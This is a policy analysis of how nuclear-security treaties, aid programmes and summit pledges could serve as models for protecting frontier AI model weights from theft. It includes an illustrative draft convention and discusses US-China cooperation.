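The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, also from 2005, fills some of the gaps. It covers all radioactive material, including hospital sources, and unlike the CPPNM it includes military material and facilities. Nilsson describes it as mainly a criminal law treaty, with the same duty to extradite or prosecute. Its duty to protect material is weaker, since parties promise only to make every effort and to take the IAEA's recommendations into account.

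The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Council decisions under that chapter bind every member state, so the resolution took effect at once without ratification, twelve years before the Amendment did. States must not help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass laws against attempts by these groups to obtain them. They must also account for, secure and physically protect the materials that could go into these weapons.

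The Council adopted the resolution quickly, and the text is somewhat imprecise as a result. It requires "appropriate effective" protection but does not define the phrase, so a government with poor security can claim that it already complies. The Council could probably act just as quickly on weights if it wanted to, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution, and a text that all three accept would probably be at least as vague.

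### Guidance that states may ignore

The detail is in guidance that no state has to follow. The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series, which began in 2006, had 48 documents by early 2025. It has four levels, from the top down: a short statement of fundamentals, recommendations, guides to carrying them out, and technical manuals. The recommendations on physical protection are numbered INFCIRC/225, and the current version is the fifth revision, from 2011.

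The IAEA's recommendations on protecting nuclear material are voluntary, but a country may have to follow them to buy reactor fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, has agreed that buyers must follow them, and many exporters have made this a condition for an export licence.

In February 2026, NTI published proposed wording for the revision now under way. Each state would run a programme against insider threats and watch continuously for new kinds of attack, instead of updating its threat description occasionally. States would have to protect the most dangerous material against at least drones, cyberattacks, and a well-placed insider working with a small, well-armed group that attacks in more than one team.

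Two other proposals address failures like those at Y-12 and Podolsk. Under the first, a unit that does not run the security system would test it with mock attacks based on real threat information. This would have been useful at Y-12, where officials relied on the contractors' self-assessments. NTI also wants states to keep weapons-usable material at fewer sites, which no version of the recommendations has advised. NTI notes that nearly all known thefts of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium involved loose material, most often powder, so it would have states process such material at as few plants as possible.

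Even if the IAEA adopts every proposal, states will remain free to ignore them. Guidance has the advantage that experts can change it without waiting for parliaments. But this guidance was last revised fifteen years ago, so being non-binding doesn't by itself make a document quick to update.

### No inspectors

The IAEA inspects for safeguards but not for security, so its inspectors aren't responsible for checking whether a thief could get at the material. In 2025 its safeguards staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and maintained about 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

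The International Physical Protection Advisory Service, or IPPAS, is the nearest thing to a security inspection. At a government's request, foreign specialists compare its laws and some of its sites with the convention and the IAEA's guidance. They give their report to the host government, which decides whether to publish any of it. The IAEA has organised a little over a hundred such missions since 1996. NTI found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested one in the past five years. Countries with fewer weaknesses to hide may also be more likely to request one.

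The convention requires states to report their laws and regulations to the IAEA, but not how well their guards perform. Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of broken cameras would help a thief, but secrecy can also hide incompetence. NTI suggests a compromise in which regulators publish their rules and their general judgement of each operator's performance, and review serious incidents in public after removing the sensitive details.

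It is hard to know how much safer the treaties have made nuclear material. The last seizure of stolen HEU in kilogram quantities was in 1994, and states had no treaty duty to guard civilian material at home until the Amendment took effect in 2016. The Amendment therefore can't explain why the large seizures stopped, though the older rules on crime may have helped.

### A draft convention on weights

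A convention on weights that followed the nuclear texts as far as possible might have nine articles. The wording below is only an illustration.

> Article 1. Protected weights are the weights of any model that falls into one of the grades in Article 2. They include any copy, compressed version or retrained version that keeps a substantial part of the model's dangerous abilities. Weights that their owner has lawfully published are not protected.

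The CPPNM defines nuclear material in one sentence, because a laboratory can identify plutonium whatever a thief has mixed it with. Weights are harder to define. If a thief trains a stolen model further, its weights change, so a court could not simply compare two files. It would need experts to judge whether one model came from the other. A model trained only on the stolen model's answers contains none of the original weights and would fall outside the convention.

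> Article 2. A technical committee sorts models into three grades by how much more harm a thief could do with them than with published models. It reviews the thresholds between grades every six months. A change takes effect after ninety days unless a third of the parties object.

The table of nuclear material quantities is part of the CPPNM, so changing a number requires a formal amendment, which would be far too slow for AI models. States already update the technical rules in several shipping conventions by a procedure like the one in Article 2, under which a state consents to a change unless it objects.

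The committee's harder problem is getting test results for unreleased models. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to show its best models to a panel with members from the other country. The committee could instead set the tests and let each government apply them to its own companies, but governments would then have a reason to grade their companies' models too low, to spare the companies the expense of protecting them.

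> Article 3. Each party is responsible for protected weights on its territory, whoever owns them, including weights its own agencies hold. It must appoint an independent regulator, license and inspect the holders, and punish those who break the rules.

Much of this carries over from the Amendment without difficulty. All twelve principles have a plausible counterpart.

| Principle in the Amendment | Counterpart for weights |
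|---|---|
| A. The state is responsible for protection | The state where the servers are is responsible |
| B. Responsibility continues during international transport | The sending state remains responsible for the copy it keeps |
| C. Laws, licences, inspections and penalties | The same |
| D. A regulator independent of those who promote nuclear energy | A regulator independent of the ministry that promotes AI |
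| E. The licence holder has the main duty to protect | The AI company and the data centre's owner agree in writing who protects what |
| F. Security culture | Staff question unusual requests for access, even from managers |
| G. Protection based on the current threat | A description of attackers like RAND's, with frequent updates |
| H. Graded approach | The grades in Article 2 |
| I. Defence in depth | Encryption, limits on outgoing data and exit searches together |
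| J. Quality assurance | Regular attempts to send out a dummy file |
| K. Contingency plans | Rehearsals for cutting connections and withdrawing keys |
| L. Confidentiality | Secrecy about the details of the defences |

A convention on weights would depart most from the CPPNM by covering government copies. A criminal can do as much damage with weights from a defence ministry as with weights from a company. The CPPNM excludes military material, and governments would want the same exception for military models. The nuclear terrorism convention covers military material, so it is a better precedent. Governments would probably accept a duty to protect their copies more readily than any inspection of them.

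> Article 4. No party may allow the transfer of protected weights to another country without an assurance that the holder there will protect them to the standard for their grade.

This follows the CPPNM's rule on exports. It would apply when, for example, an American company placed a copy of its model in a data centre in the Gulf to serve customers there. The company could enforce the assurance by withholding the decryption key from any machine that didn't meet the standard. The article would also give other countries a reason to adopt the standard, because a country that wanted the best models on local servers would have to protect them. The suppliers' group gives countries a similar reason in the case of nuclear fuel.

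> Article 5. Each party must make it a crime to copy or pass on protected weights without permission, or to obtain them by fraud, bribery or threats. Holding or running stolen weights is a crime if it causes or is likely to cause serious harm. Attempting, organising or helping with any of these acts is also a crime.

The convention has to name copying as the crime, because "theft" would not cover it in many legal systems, where theft means taking something with the intention of depriving the owner of it. In the 1970s case *Oxford v Moss*, an English court decided that a student who got hold of an exam paper before the exam had not stolen the information in it. The condition about harm comes from the CPPNM, which treats unauthorised possession in the same way. Without that condition, a student who downloaded a leaked model out of curiosity would be committing an international crime.

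> Article 6. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite him or hand the case to its prosecutors.

For ordinary criminals, the CPPNM's rules on jurisdiction need only small changes. A hacker in one country might go through servers in a second to copy weights stored in a third that belong to a company in a fourth. The CPPNM gives jurisdiction to the country where the crime happened and the thief's country of nationality. A weights convention should add the country where the owner is based, and state that the crime happens both where the copied file was stored and where the hacker was.

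> Article 7. Each party must staff a contact point day and night. On request, the party must preserve server records, stop a transfer under way and seize any copies it finds.

Nuclear states promise to return stolen material, but returning stolen weights would achieve little because the owner still has them, and a fast response would be far more useful. Under the CPPNM, states coordinate through diplomatic or other agreed channels, but a thief with a fast connection can copy a large model in half an hour. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which Russia and China never joined, already provides for contact points that are available at all hours and for quick orders to preserve data. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its own cybercrime convention, which began as a Russian initiative and has a similar network. Much of Articles 5 to 7 could therefore be a short addition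 to existing cybercrime law, though those treaties contain no duty to protect weights in the first place.

> Article 8. Each party must report its laws and any confirmed theft to a secretariat. For each holder in the top grade, it must also report the date and general result of the latest independent test.

The last sentence goes further than anything in the nuclear conventions. The report would at least show whether anyone had tried to break in recently, without the kind of inspection the IAEA avoids. The holder should fix what the test found before the report is made. A government could still lie, and other parties could not check. Reviewers could visit by invitation, as they do for nuclear sites, but a company would be foolish to show its defences to experts from a country that might want to steal from it, so visits between allies are more realistic.

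> Article 9. The parties meet every two years to review the convention. It enters into force when five states have ratified it.

The nuclear parties wait at least five years between review conferences. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it falls to about 1/180 in five years, so many more actors could train a model that once belonged in the top grade. Reviews every two years would still be slow, but the committee in Article 2 would handle urgent changes.

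The low number of ratifications reflects how few countries hold the most dangerous weights. A convention without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading models, but requiring both by name could keep it from entering into force. The treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years after its adoption. A few willing countries could start with common standards and let others join later.

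### When a signatory is the thief

The nuclear conventions are based on the assumption that governments are on the same side against thieves. That was true even during the Cold War. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed the CPPNM in 1980, within months of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Each could make its own plutonium and had little to gain from stealing the other's. The Soviet Union did steal bomb designs, but the CPPNM doesn't cover designs, so it is no precedent for a treaty in which governments agree to protect something they also try to steal from each other.

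This problem is most serious in Article 6. If a Chinese or American intelligence officer copied the weights of a rival country's best model, his government would have to extradite him or refer him for prosecution for obeying orders, which no government would do. Extradition law has traditionally treated spying as a political offence, but the 2005 Amendment removed political motive as grounds for refusing extradition. States would either exempt their own agents or sign the convention and ignore the duty. Resolution 1540 avoids the problem by defining a non-state actor as someone who isn't acting under a state's lawful authority.

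An exemption also makes it easier to shelter criminals. Some hackers work both for a government and for themselves, and investigators often can't tell whom a given hack was for. A government that wants to protect such a person can open an investigation and never finish it. Pakistan pardoned Khan, and other governments could do little about it.

The usual reply is that rivals can still cooperate against criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this shared interest when they compare weights to fissile material. Chan makes a similar case in *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. He argues that the two countries develop and run most of the leading models, and that both would suffer from attacks on their infrastructure. He suggests common safety guidelines,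 so that a malicious user can't switch to the country with looser rules. He also wants the two governments to exchange information about people who try to misuse models, and to have an emergency channel in case a third party makes an attack on one country look like the other's work.

The Chinese participants broadly agree, but add conditions. Qi Haotian would begin with small technical steps that build trust, and warns against rules that hold back poorer countries' development. Zheng Lefeng thinks the controls on nuclear material can't simply be copied, because AI is cheap, commercial and easy to replicate. For the same reasons, Zheng thinks an agreement between two countries would be only a start. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubts that such efforts will succeed if the major powers are using advanced technology against each other.

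All four write about AI misuse in general, not stolen weights. Some of their objections are weaker when applied to theft. Anyone can misuse a model that is on sale, but only a few companies hold the weights of the leading closed models, so an agreement between two governments would cover much of what needs protecting. Qi's concern about development still applies. Chinese officials could see a treaty that stops others from getting American weights as another American restriction on technology, especially since leading Chinese developers publish their own weights.

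Countries could agree on a minimum standard without giving up espionage, because the protection that stops criminals is not enough to stop a leading intelligence agency. If the convention required RAND's SL3 for the top grade of weights, each country would be safer from crime syndicates and most insiders, while foreign spies would lose little of their ability to steal weights. Each country would still decide for itself whether to adopt SL4 or SL5, and each has a strong reason to pay for that protection anyway. The drawback is that the treaty would do almost nothing to stop the most capable thieves.

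That gap also weakens the protection against criminals. A government that steals weights becomes another holder, and criminals may then steal from it. This happened with a hacking tool in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. Within weeks, other attackers had used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The duty in Article 3 to protect government copies is meant for this case. A government would never declare weights it had stolen, but it could still guard them properly, and doing so would be in its own interest.

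Cooperating after a theft would be harder than agreeing on minimum security standards. To get help from the Chinese government, an American company would have to reveal that someone had taken its weights and perhaps how it had noticed. Chinese intelligence could use that information to find the stolen copy or to avoid detection in a future theft, so the company might reasonably prefer to say nothing. States would probably exchange warnings about known criminal groups long before they helped each other recover a model.

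Governments have tried once to limit state theft directly. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to give its companies a commercial advantage. Security firms reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also did not cover spying for national security. A frontier model has both commercial and military value, so either government could claim that stealing one was permissible espionage. A ban on stealing weights would have to cover theft for either purpose, which would require intelligence agencies to give up one of their most valuable targets.

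## Cooperative Threat Reduction and helping a rival protect its holdings

From the early 1990s until 2014, the United States paid for fences, alarms and accounting systems at nuclear sites in Russia, which had recently been its main enemy. This is the closest precedent for helping a rival protect model weights. It worked because Russia was short of money, both governments feared terrorists, and American experts could improve security at Russian storage sites without revealing how their own weapons worked. The United States and China meet these conditions only in part, so help with protecting weights would probably have to be limited to published standards, warnings and training.

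### Russia's nuclear material after 1991

The Soviet Union protected its nuclear material mainly by watching workers closely and punishing violations severely. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Soviet collapse exposed weak fences and poor accounting. Russia inherited an estimated 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, along with 18,000 to 25,000 warheads. Guards and scientists went months without pay. Smirnov's thefts at Podolsk date from this period. Members of Congress also worried that weapon scientists would sell what they knew.

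In late 1991 Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent the warheads on their territory to Russia. In 1994 American teams also flew about 600 kilograms of HEU from a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan to Y-12 in Tennessee.

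### What American money bought

The Department of Energy ran most of the work on nuclear material. Teams from its laboratories planned the improvements at each site with the Russian staff and usually made them in two stages.

"Rapid upgrades" took six to twelve months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put seals on containers. Sites also introduced a two-person rule. "Comprehensive upgrades" took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory. The department also helped sites move their guards closer to the material. It gave the guards radios, helmets and winter uniforms but was not allowed to supply weapons or pay wages.

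Securing doors and windows first gave quick results but did little to stop employees from stealing material. American officials considered insiders the greatest threat, yet most measures against them, such as barcodes on containers, came in the second stage.

By the end of the 2006 budget year, the two departments had spent over $2.2 billion on securing material and warheads in Russia and other countries, including $1.3 billion on material. The Department of Energy reported that it had "secured" 175 of 210 buildings. It counted a building as secured after the first stage of upgrades, and GAO found that 51 of the 175 still lacked some of the planned upgrades. Excluding those 51, the share completed falls from 83 to 59 per cent. The two departments had also finished work at 62 of 97 warhead sites.

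The easier buildings had tended to get new security systems first. An earlier GAO audit with the same title, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (March 2000), found that 113 of the 332 buildings that needed new systems had them, and most of those 113 held only small amounts of material.

These figures don't measure how much harder theft became. Known seizures of HEU in kilogram quantities ended in the mid-1990s, when the upgrades had barely begun, so the upgrades can't be the reason they ended. The upgrades may have helped prevent later thefts, but Russia's economic recovery may also have helped by giving staff less reason to steal.

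### Getting into secret sites

The Department of Energy had to enter a building to check the design of its security system and confirm that the equipment the department had paid for was in place. Many of the buildings were in closed cities where Russia made nuclear weapons.

Contact between scientists made the cooperation possible. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, visited their Russian counterparts. From 1994 American and Russian laboratories signed contracts for security work directly with each other, which was faster than waiting for their governments to agree on every project. A demonstration system at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow gave other Russian sites a model to copy.

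Access to the most sensitive sites remained difficult. A 2001 agreement specified which Americans could visit, how often and for how long, but GAO judged that it had done little to speed up the work at many important sites. The two sides later made more progress by replacing some visits with remote video, and in 2005 they signed a plan that covered 20 sites.

The plan left out two plants where Russia assembles and dismantles warheads. The Department of Energy believed these plants held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. In November 2004 the department showed senior Russian officials its own equivalent, the Pantex plant in Texas, hoping for an invitation in return. Russia's nuclear agency refused to allow visits and turned down help that did not require them, so the programme never reached some of the largest stocks.

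### Turning bomb uranium into reactor fuel

The United States also reduced the amount of material that needed guarding. In 1993 it agreed to buy 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled Russian warheads, equal to about two fifths of the HEU that remains in the world today. Russia diluted the uranium before shipping it. Mixing 1 kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium with about 30 kilograms of 1.5 per cent uranium gives 31 kilograms at roughly 4.4 per cent, suitable for a power station. A thief would need an enrichment plant to turn the diluted uranium back into bomb material.

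Deliveries of the Russian uranium ended in 2013. For much of the program, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Russia earned more than $10 billion, and because power companies bought the fuel, taxpayers bore little of the cost. The American company that bought the uranium also enriched its own, so it sometimes had commercial reasons to want less from Russia.

A worldwide programme that began in 2009 dealt with smaller amounts. By the end of 2013, according to Exchange Monitor, it had removed 1,581 kilograms of HEU and plutonium and diluted 4,900 kilograms of HEU, exceeding both targets. In the same period the Department of Energy upgraded 32 buildings in Russia, 11 fewer than planned.

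Model weights have no good equivalent of this purchase. A government could pay a developer to delete a dangerous model, but it couldn't confirm that no copy remained.

### Upkeep, and the end of cooperation

Equipment from abroad is of little use if nobody maintains it. At one Russian site, the Department of Energy finished its upgrades in 1998, lost access from 1999 to 2002, and then found them in severe disrepair. Repairs cost about $800,000. Congress wanted Russia to pay for and run the systems alone by January 2013, but later extended the deadline to January 2018.

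GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compares how well 25 Russian sites could maintain their systems at the time of a 2010 audit and in later assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014. American teams rated each site on seven points, including staff training, testing and knowledge of running costs. The later assessments had about 50 percent more high ratings and about half as many low ones. The sites were becoming less dependent on American help, though many still had low scores.

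The main legal agreement expired in June 2013, and the two countries continued under a different one. In December 2014 Russia ended nearly all the cooperation in response to American sanctions over Ukraine, before the handover was complete. At one site, several kilometres of new fencing, with guard towers and sensors, were unfinished. At another, Russia dropped a $1 million plan to move the guards' building closer to the material.

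The United States also came to know less about the sites, and by 2020 GAO could find little specific information about their condition. Independent experts thought Russia had probably kept up its defences against outsiders but was not doing enough about insiders. Every year from the 2015 budget onwards, Congress largely barred new spending on nuclear security in Russia, and at the time of GAO's audit no energy secretary had waived the ban. The people GAO interviewed expected Russia to accept any future work only as an equal partner, which would mean training and exchanges instead of American-funded construction.

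### The training centre in Beijing

American and Chinese nuclear scientists came into contact through ordinary physics. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by a former director of Los Alamos, recounts how one of his predecessors, Harold Agnew, met the Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang at a Washington banquet in 1979. Agnew said his interest was "defense science". He didn't know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. The meeting led to an invitation to China, and Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. With his hosts' permission, he took home pieces of rock for American scientists, who wanted to know how the ground there would affect seismic signals.

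American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on security and arms control from 1994 until 1999, ending after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker rejects the view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft, and argues that cooperation helped China become a more responsible nuclear state. He took part in the cooperation, and China would have needed better regulation anyway as it built more reactors. Still, his account gives some reason to doubt that contact benefits only the weaker side.

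Some contact resumed. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and included work on protection against nuclear terrorism. The two governments' largest joint project was a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which they agreed to build in January 2011 and which opened in 2016. Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, writes that a Chinese state body runs the centre and trains staff from across the Asia-Pacific in testing equipment, detecting intruders, responding to attacks and stopping smugglers. He thinks relations are now so poor that the two governments could hardly build such a centre today.

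Official contact on nuclear security has since broken down, but experts still meet. NTI (2026) and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue at the centre on 28–29 July 2026. Participants discussed new reactor types, uses of AI in nuclear security and the coming review of the amended CPPNM. According to Thorpe, they agreed that people must remain involved in decisions when nuclear plants use AI, and that militaries should not attack nuclear plants. The programme did not include the protection of AI models.

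A training centre avoids much of the access problem in Russia. Instructors can show how a sensor works on a practice fence, and nobody has to see where the host country keeps its plutonium. But the foreign partner never learns whether the real sites have improved.

### Which conditions hold for model weights

Russia let American teams into secret sites largely because it couldn't pay for the work itself. As it recovered, it became less willing to accept aid. China's leading AI developers can pay for their own security. Moonshot AI could afford to train Kimi K3, and the Chinese government can afford guards and secure servers for any company it considers important. American money would buy little influence or access there, and Chinese money would buy even less in the United States. But China wasn't destitute when it agreed to the Beijing centre, so a rich country may still accept joint training.

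Fear of third parties applies better to model weights. Terrorist attacks in Russia gave the government there its own reasons to protect nuclear material, and the United States and China would both suffer if criminals stole a powerful model. But the two governments also have reason to steal weights from each other, so a Chinese company that accepted American help against criminals would be accepting it from one of the governments most likely to steal its weights.

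The remaining condition is that the helper can keep its own secrets. According to Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with rivals, this depends on how complex the technology is. A simple method can be passed on as an idea, but sharing a complex one requires experts to work together for a long time, because much of the skill is hard to write down. The experts also have to trust each other not to use the contact to learn about weapon designs.

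The United States has been selective about helping other countries with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s it told the Soviet Union about the principle, and Soviet engineers could develop their own version. In the 1990s it declined to help China with more advanced locks, partly for fear of revealing too much about its own warheads. After 2001 it paid for fences and other equipment for Pakistan's nuclear sites but withheld the locks. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), this was partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons readier for use if it had better control over them.

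Much of the knowledge about protecting weights is simple in Ding's sense, and a lot of it is already public. Anyone in China can read RAND's 262 controls for SL3 or the draft SL5 standard. Rules on exit searches, two-person access and limits on outgoing data reveal nothing about how an American model works.

Help becomes more sensitive when it involves particular systems. An American team that tested a Chinese data centre would learn where its defences were weak. The team would also have to decide whether to report software flaws that American intelligence was using elsewhere. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report their products' flaws to the government within two days, so a warning to one company could quickly reach Chinese intelligence.

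Visits are also more dangerous for weights than they were for plutonium. An American who inspected a Russian vault couldn't steal its plutonium from home in Tennessee, but a hacker anywhere can use what a visitor learned about a network. Agnew's rocks show that even a friendly guest may collect information for his government. The Russian plants that refused all access suggest that a developer would keep foreigners out of the places where it held its most valuable model.

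### Should an American body help a Chinese developer?

The case for helping is that a theft in China can harm the United States as much as a theft at home. Suppose that each country has one comparable closed model, and that criminals have a 2 per cent chance of stealing the American one in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of stealing the Chinese one. These numbers are invented, and the example treats the thefts as independent.

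| Change in security | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Halve the American risk | 10.9% |
| Halve the Chinese risk | 6.9% |

On these figures, Americans would gain far more from better security at the Chinese company than at their own. If the American company had the weaker security, China would have the same reason to help it. Nobody outside the companies knows which is less secure. The argument applies only to models more capable than any the public can download.

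RAND adds that early contact can make later cooperation possible. It says that a history of contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on permissive action links, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Experts who already know each other may also be able to warn each other quickly after a theft.

Intelligence agencies have the most obvious reason to object to helping a rival secure its weights. Copying the weights is one way to learn what the rival's best model can do, and better security would make that harder. The objection is weaker for protection at SL3, which stops criminals but not leading intelligence agencies. Even at that level, the Chinese developer would have to consider whether the Americans had left themselves a way in.

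Help can also spread know-how that makes a rival stronger. RAND compares AI safety measures to seat belts and brakes, which may let a driver go faster. It is writing about AI safety in general, not theft, but the comparison applies here too. A Chinese company with better-protected servers could put its models to more sensitive military uses. Staff who learn how an American company detects the copying of weights would also know more about how to avoid detection. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but thinks that even a few months' delay could matter.

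Help protecting the weights of a model such as Kimi K3 would be pointless once the developer publishes them, but it could matter before then. If a developer tests a model for three months before release, a thief who gets the weights on the first day has them for three months before others can get the model and study its dangers. Some Chinese companies have also kept strong models closed. A programme would have to concentrate on these and on unreleased models, which are the ones a company is least willing to discuss with foreigners.

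Chinese help for an American developer would face the same objections. An American company would be very unlikely to let a Chinese state body examine its network, and the US government would probably forbid it. China could still pass on the names of criminals offering stolen weights for sale, which the company could use without giving anyone access to its network.

Together, the objections seem decisive against sending experts into each other's data centres or supplying security hardware, but they are much weaker against help that either side can check for itself. Encryption offers a precedent. In the late 1990s the American standards institute NIST ran an open competition for a new cipher and chose a Belgian design after cryptographers around the world had tried to break it. Users in rival countries could rely on the result without trusting NIST. This mattered because NIST later endorsed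 a random-number generator that the National Security Agency had probably weakened. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

Security tools for weights could be developed the same way, with published designs and code that both sides try to break before using. The two countries could also set up a practice data centre, similar to the nuclear security centre in Beijing, with ordinary servers and a dummy model. Staff would rehearse detecting a theft and cutting the connection, and each company would then test its own real systems in private. The governments might arrange this through the official AI dialogue they agreed to in 2026. RAND considers non-technical subjects such as incident reporting a safer start, and notes that all three Chinese AI regulations at the time already required some form of incident reporting.

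### Allies and smaller developers

Allies are easier to help because they already share intelligence and have ways to vet each other's staff. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) names Britain and Japan as partners for the United States if work with China proves impossible. The paper covers AI governance in general, but the same choice makes sense for security. An American team could run mock attacks on a British or Japanese developer and report most of what it found. Some suspicion would remain, since allies also spy on each other and a company might fear that its trade secrets would reach an American competitor.

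Smaller developers are closest to Russia's position in the 1990s. A company with a hundred employees may have a model worth stealing but no team to watch its network at night. Only developers whose models could do serious harm would need public help. A government could pay for mock attacks, staff training and the controls in RAND's SL3 programme, on the condition that its testers get access.

Nuclear aid also included moving material to fewer, better-protected sites. A small developer could similarly keep its weights in a secure data centre shared with other companies instead of building its own. This would save money, but the shared centre would be a more valuable target, and the developer would depend on the centre's operator. A French or Japanese company might therefore insist on a centre in its own country.

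Such a programme should pay for upkeep from the start. A grant that pays for monitoring equipment but not for staff to check its alarms would repeat the mistake that cost $800,000 at the Russian site. The government should also count a developer as secure only after testers have tried and failed to extract the weights. The 51 unfinished buildings show how easily a programme can count buying security equipment as success. Testing would have to continue after the grant ended, because staff leave and software changes.

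## The Nuclear Security Summits and voluntary pledges by leaders

American aid improved security at particular sites, but many governments still gave little attention to nuclear theft. Between 2010 and 2016, Barack Obama tried to change this by gathering about fifty leaders every two years and asking each to announce something their country would do. Many countries gave up highly enriched uranium (HEU) or passed new laws, though some would have done so anyway. AI summits have also relied on voluntary pledges, but those on model weights have come from companies and are worded so loosely that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has kept them.

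### Who came, and why leaders

In April 2009 Obama set a goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met in Washington in April 2010, Seoul in March 2012, The Hague in March 2014 and Washington again in spring 2016.

*Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews with people involved in the process. It found that the organisers invited leaders mainly to get nuclear security onto their agendas, hoping that this would prompt the officials under them to act. Removing uranium from a research reactor can involve the ministries of science, finance and foreign affairs, and each minister can commit only their own. A president who has to announce something abroad on a fixed date has a reason to settle disputes between the ministries before then.

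American officials first wanted to invite about 20 countries, since few countries hold material usable in a bomb and a small group could have a proper discussion. The list grew to 47 for the first summit and 52 for the second. That was too many for detailed talks, but it left out most countries, including some, such as Bulgaria, that wanted to attend. CSIS reports that their exclusion caused lasting resentment. When ministers met in December 2016 to agree on a wider statement, countries that had not attended the summits refused to build on their conclusions.

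Involving leaders also tied nuclear security to their other disputes. Before the Seoul summit, several countries demanded stronger language on nuclear disarmament, and negotiators agreed on a text only in the final days.

### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit ended with a communiqué that was weak because every participant had to accept it. The national pledges were more useful. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) say Obama asked leaders to bring "house gifts" to the first summit, meaning actions their own countries would take. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington non-profit, 29 countries made more than 50 specific pledges there. Canada and Ukraine promised to give up HEU, and Mexico promised to convert its research reactor to uranium that cannot be used in a bomb.

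From 2012 onwards, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as gift baskets. A country that disliked one could stay out but could not weaken it for the others. Malin and Roth (2016), in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, count 18 gift baskets and nine joint statements at the last summit, on subjects such as insider threats, transport and cybersecurity. Only Gabon, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia joined none of them. But a country with poor security can decline to join the most demanding baskets.

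### A joint pledge from signature to effect

At The Hague in March 2014, 35 countries signed a joint statement on carrying out nuclear security measures. *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, a summary from WINS, an institute that trains nuclear security managers, lists the joint statement's four commitments. Countries would subscribe to the IAEA's statement of fundamentals, "meet the intent" of the IAEA's recommendations, keep improving their nuclear security, including through self-assessments and periodic reviews by foreign experts, and make sure that the people responsible for security were competent. The joint statement also proposes 14 optional actions, according to NTI's *INFCIRC869 Implementation Guide*.

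In October 2014 the Netherlands asked the IAEA to circulate the statement to all its members, and the agency published it as INFCIRC/869. The pledge could then outlast the summits, and countries that had not taken part in them could sign it. Jordan joined in November 2015, the first country to do so outside a summit, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. China and India followed in 2016, bringing the total to 38. Malin and Roth consider these two countries' decision to join important because neither had previously been open to such initiatives. Russia and Pakistan refused to sign.

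It is harder to show that signing changed how countries guarded their material. In 2016 at least six countries still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities, and three of them (the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) had signed the pledge two years earlier. They had not clearly broken it, because a country can claim to meet the "intent" of a recommendation by other means, such as stationing armed police nearby.

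Foreign reviews are easier to count. China hosted its first IAEA security review in 2017, a year after signing, which is probably the best evidence that the pledge had some effect. NTI also lists a mission to the United States and a follow-up visit to Japan, both in 2024. But Kuwait, which was not among the 38 signatories, hosted a mission in 2023, and some countries had invited reviewers long before the pledge existed. The pledge sets no interval between reviews, so a country could host one in ten years and still claim to comply.

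### How much the summits achieved

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) says that the summits led countries to take more than 935 "actions", which is the most widely quoted figure for the summits. Kutchesfahani and Davenport, who worked on the underlying study, call the same 935 "commitments", so the figure is a count of promises and does not show how many countries kept. The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security had earlier found that countries completed roughly 80 per cent of their 2010 national pledges by the time of the Seoul summit. That rate is high, but countries chose their own pledges and could pick easy ones.

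Some pledges were easier to meet than they looked. Chile counted the removal of its HEU as a contribution to the April 2010 summit, but the shipment had left in March. Russia shut down its last plutonium production reactor in the week of the summit, under a 1990s agreement with the United States. The United States had also been taking back reactor fuel from other countries since the 1990s, so some countries would have given up their HEU without any summit.

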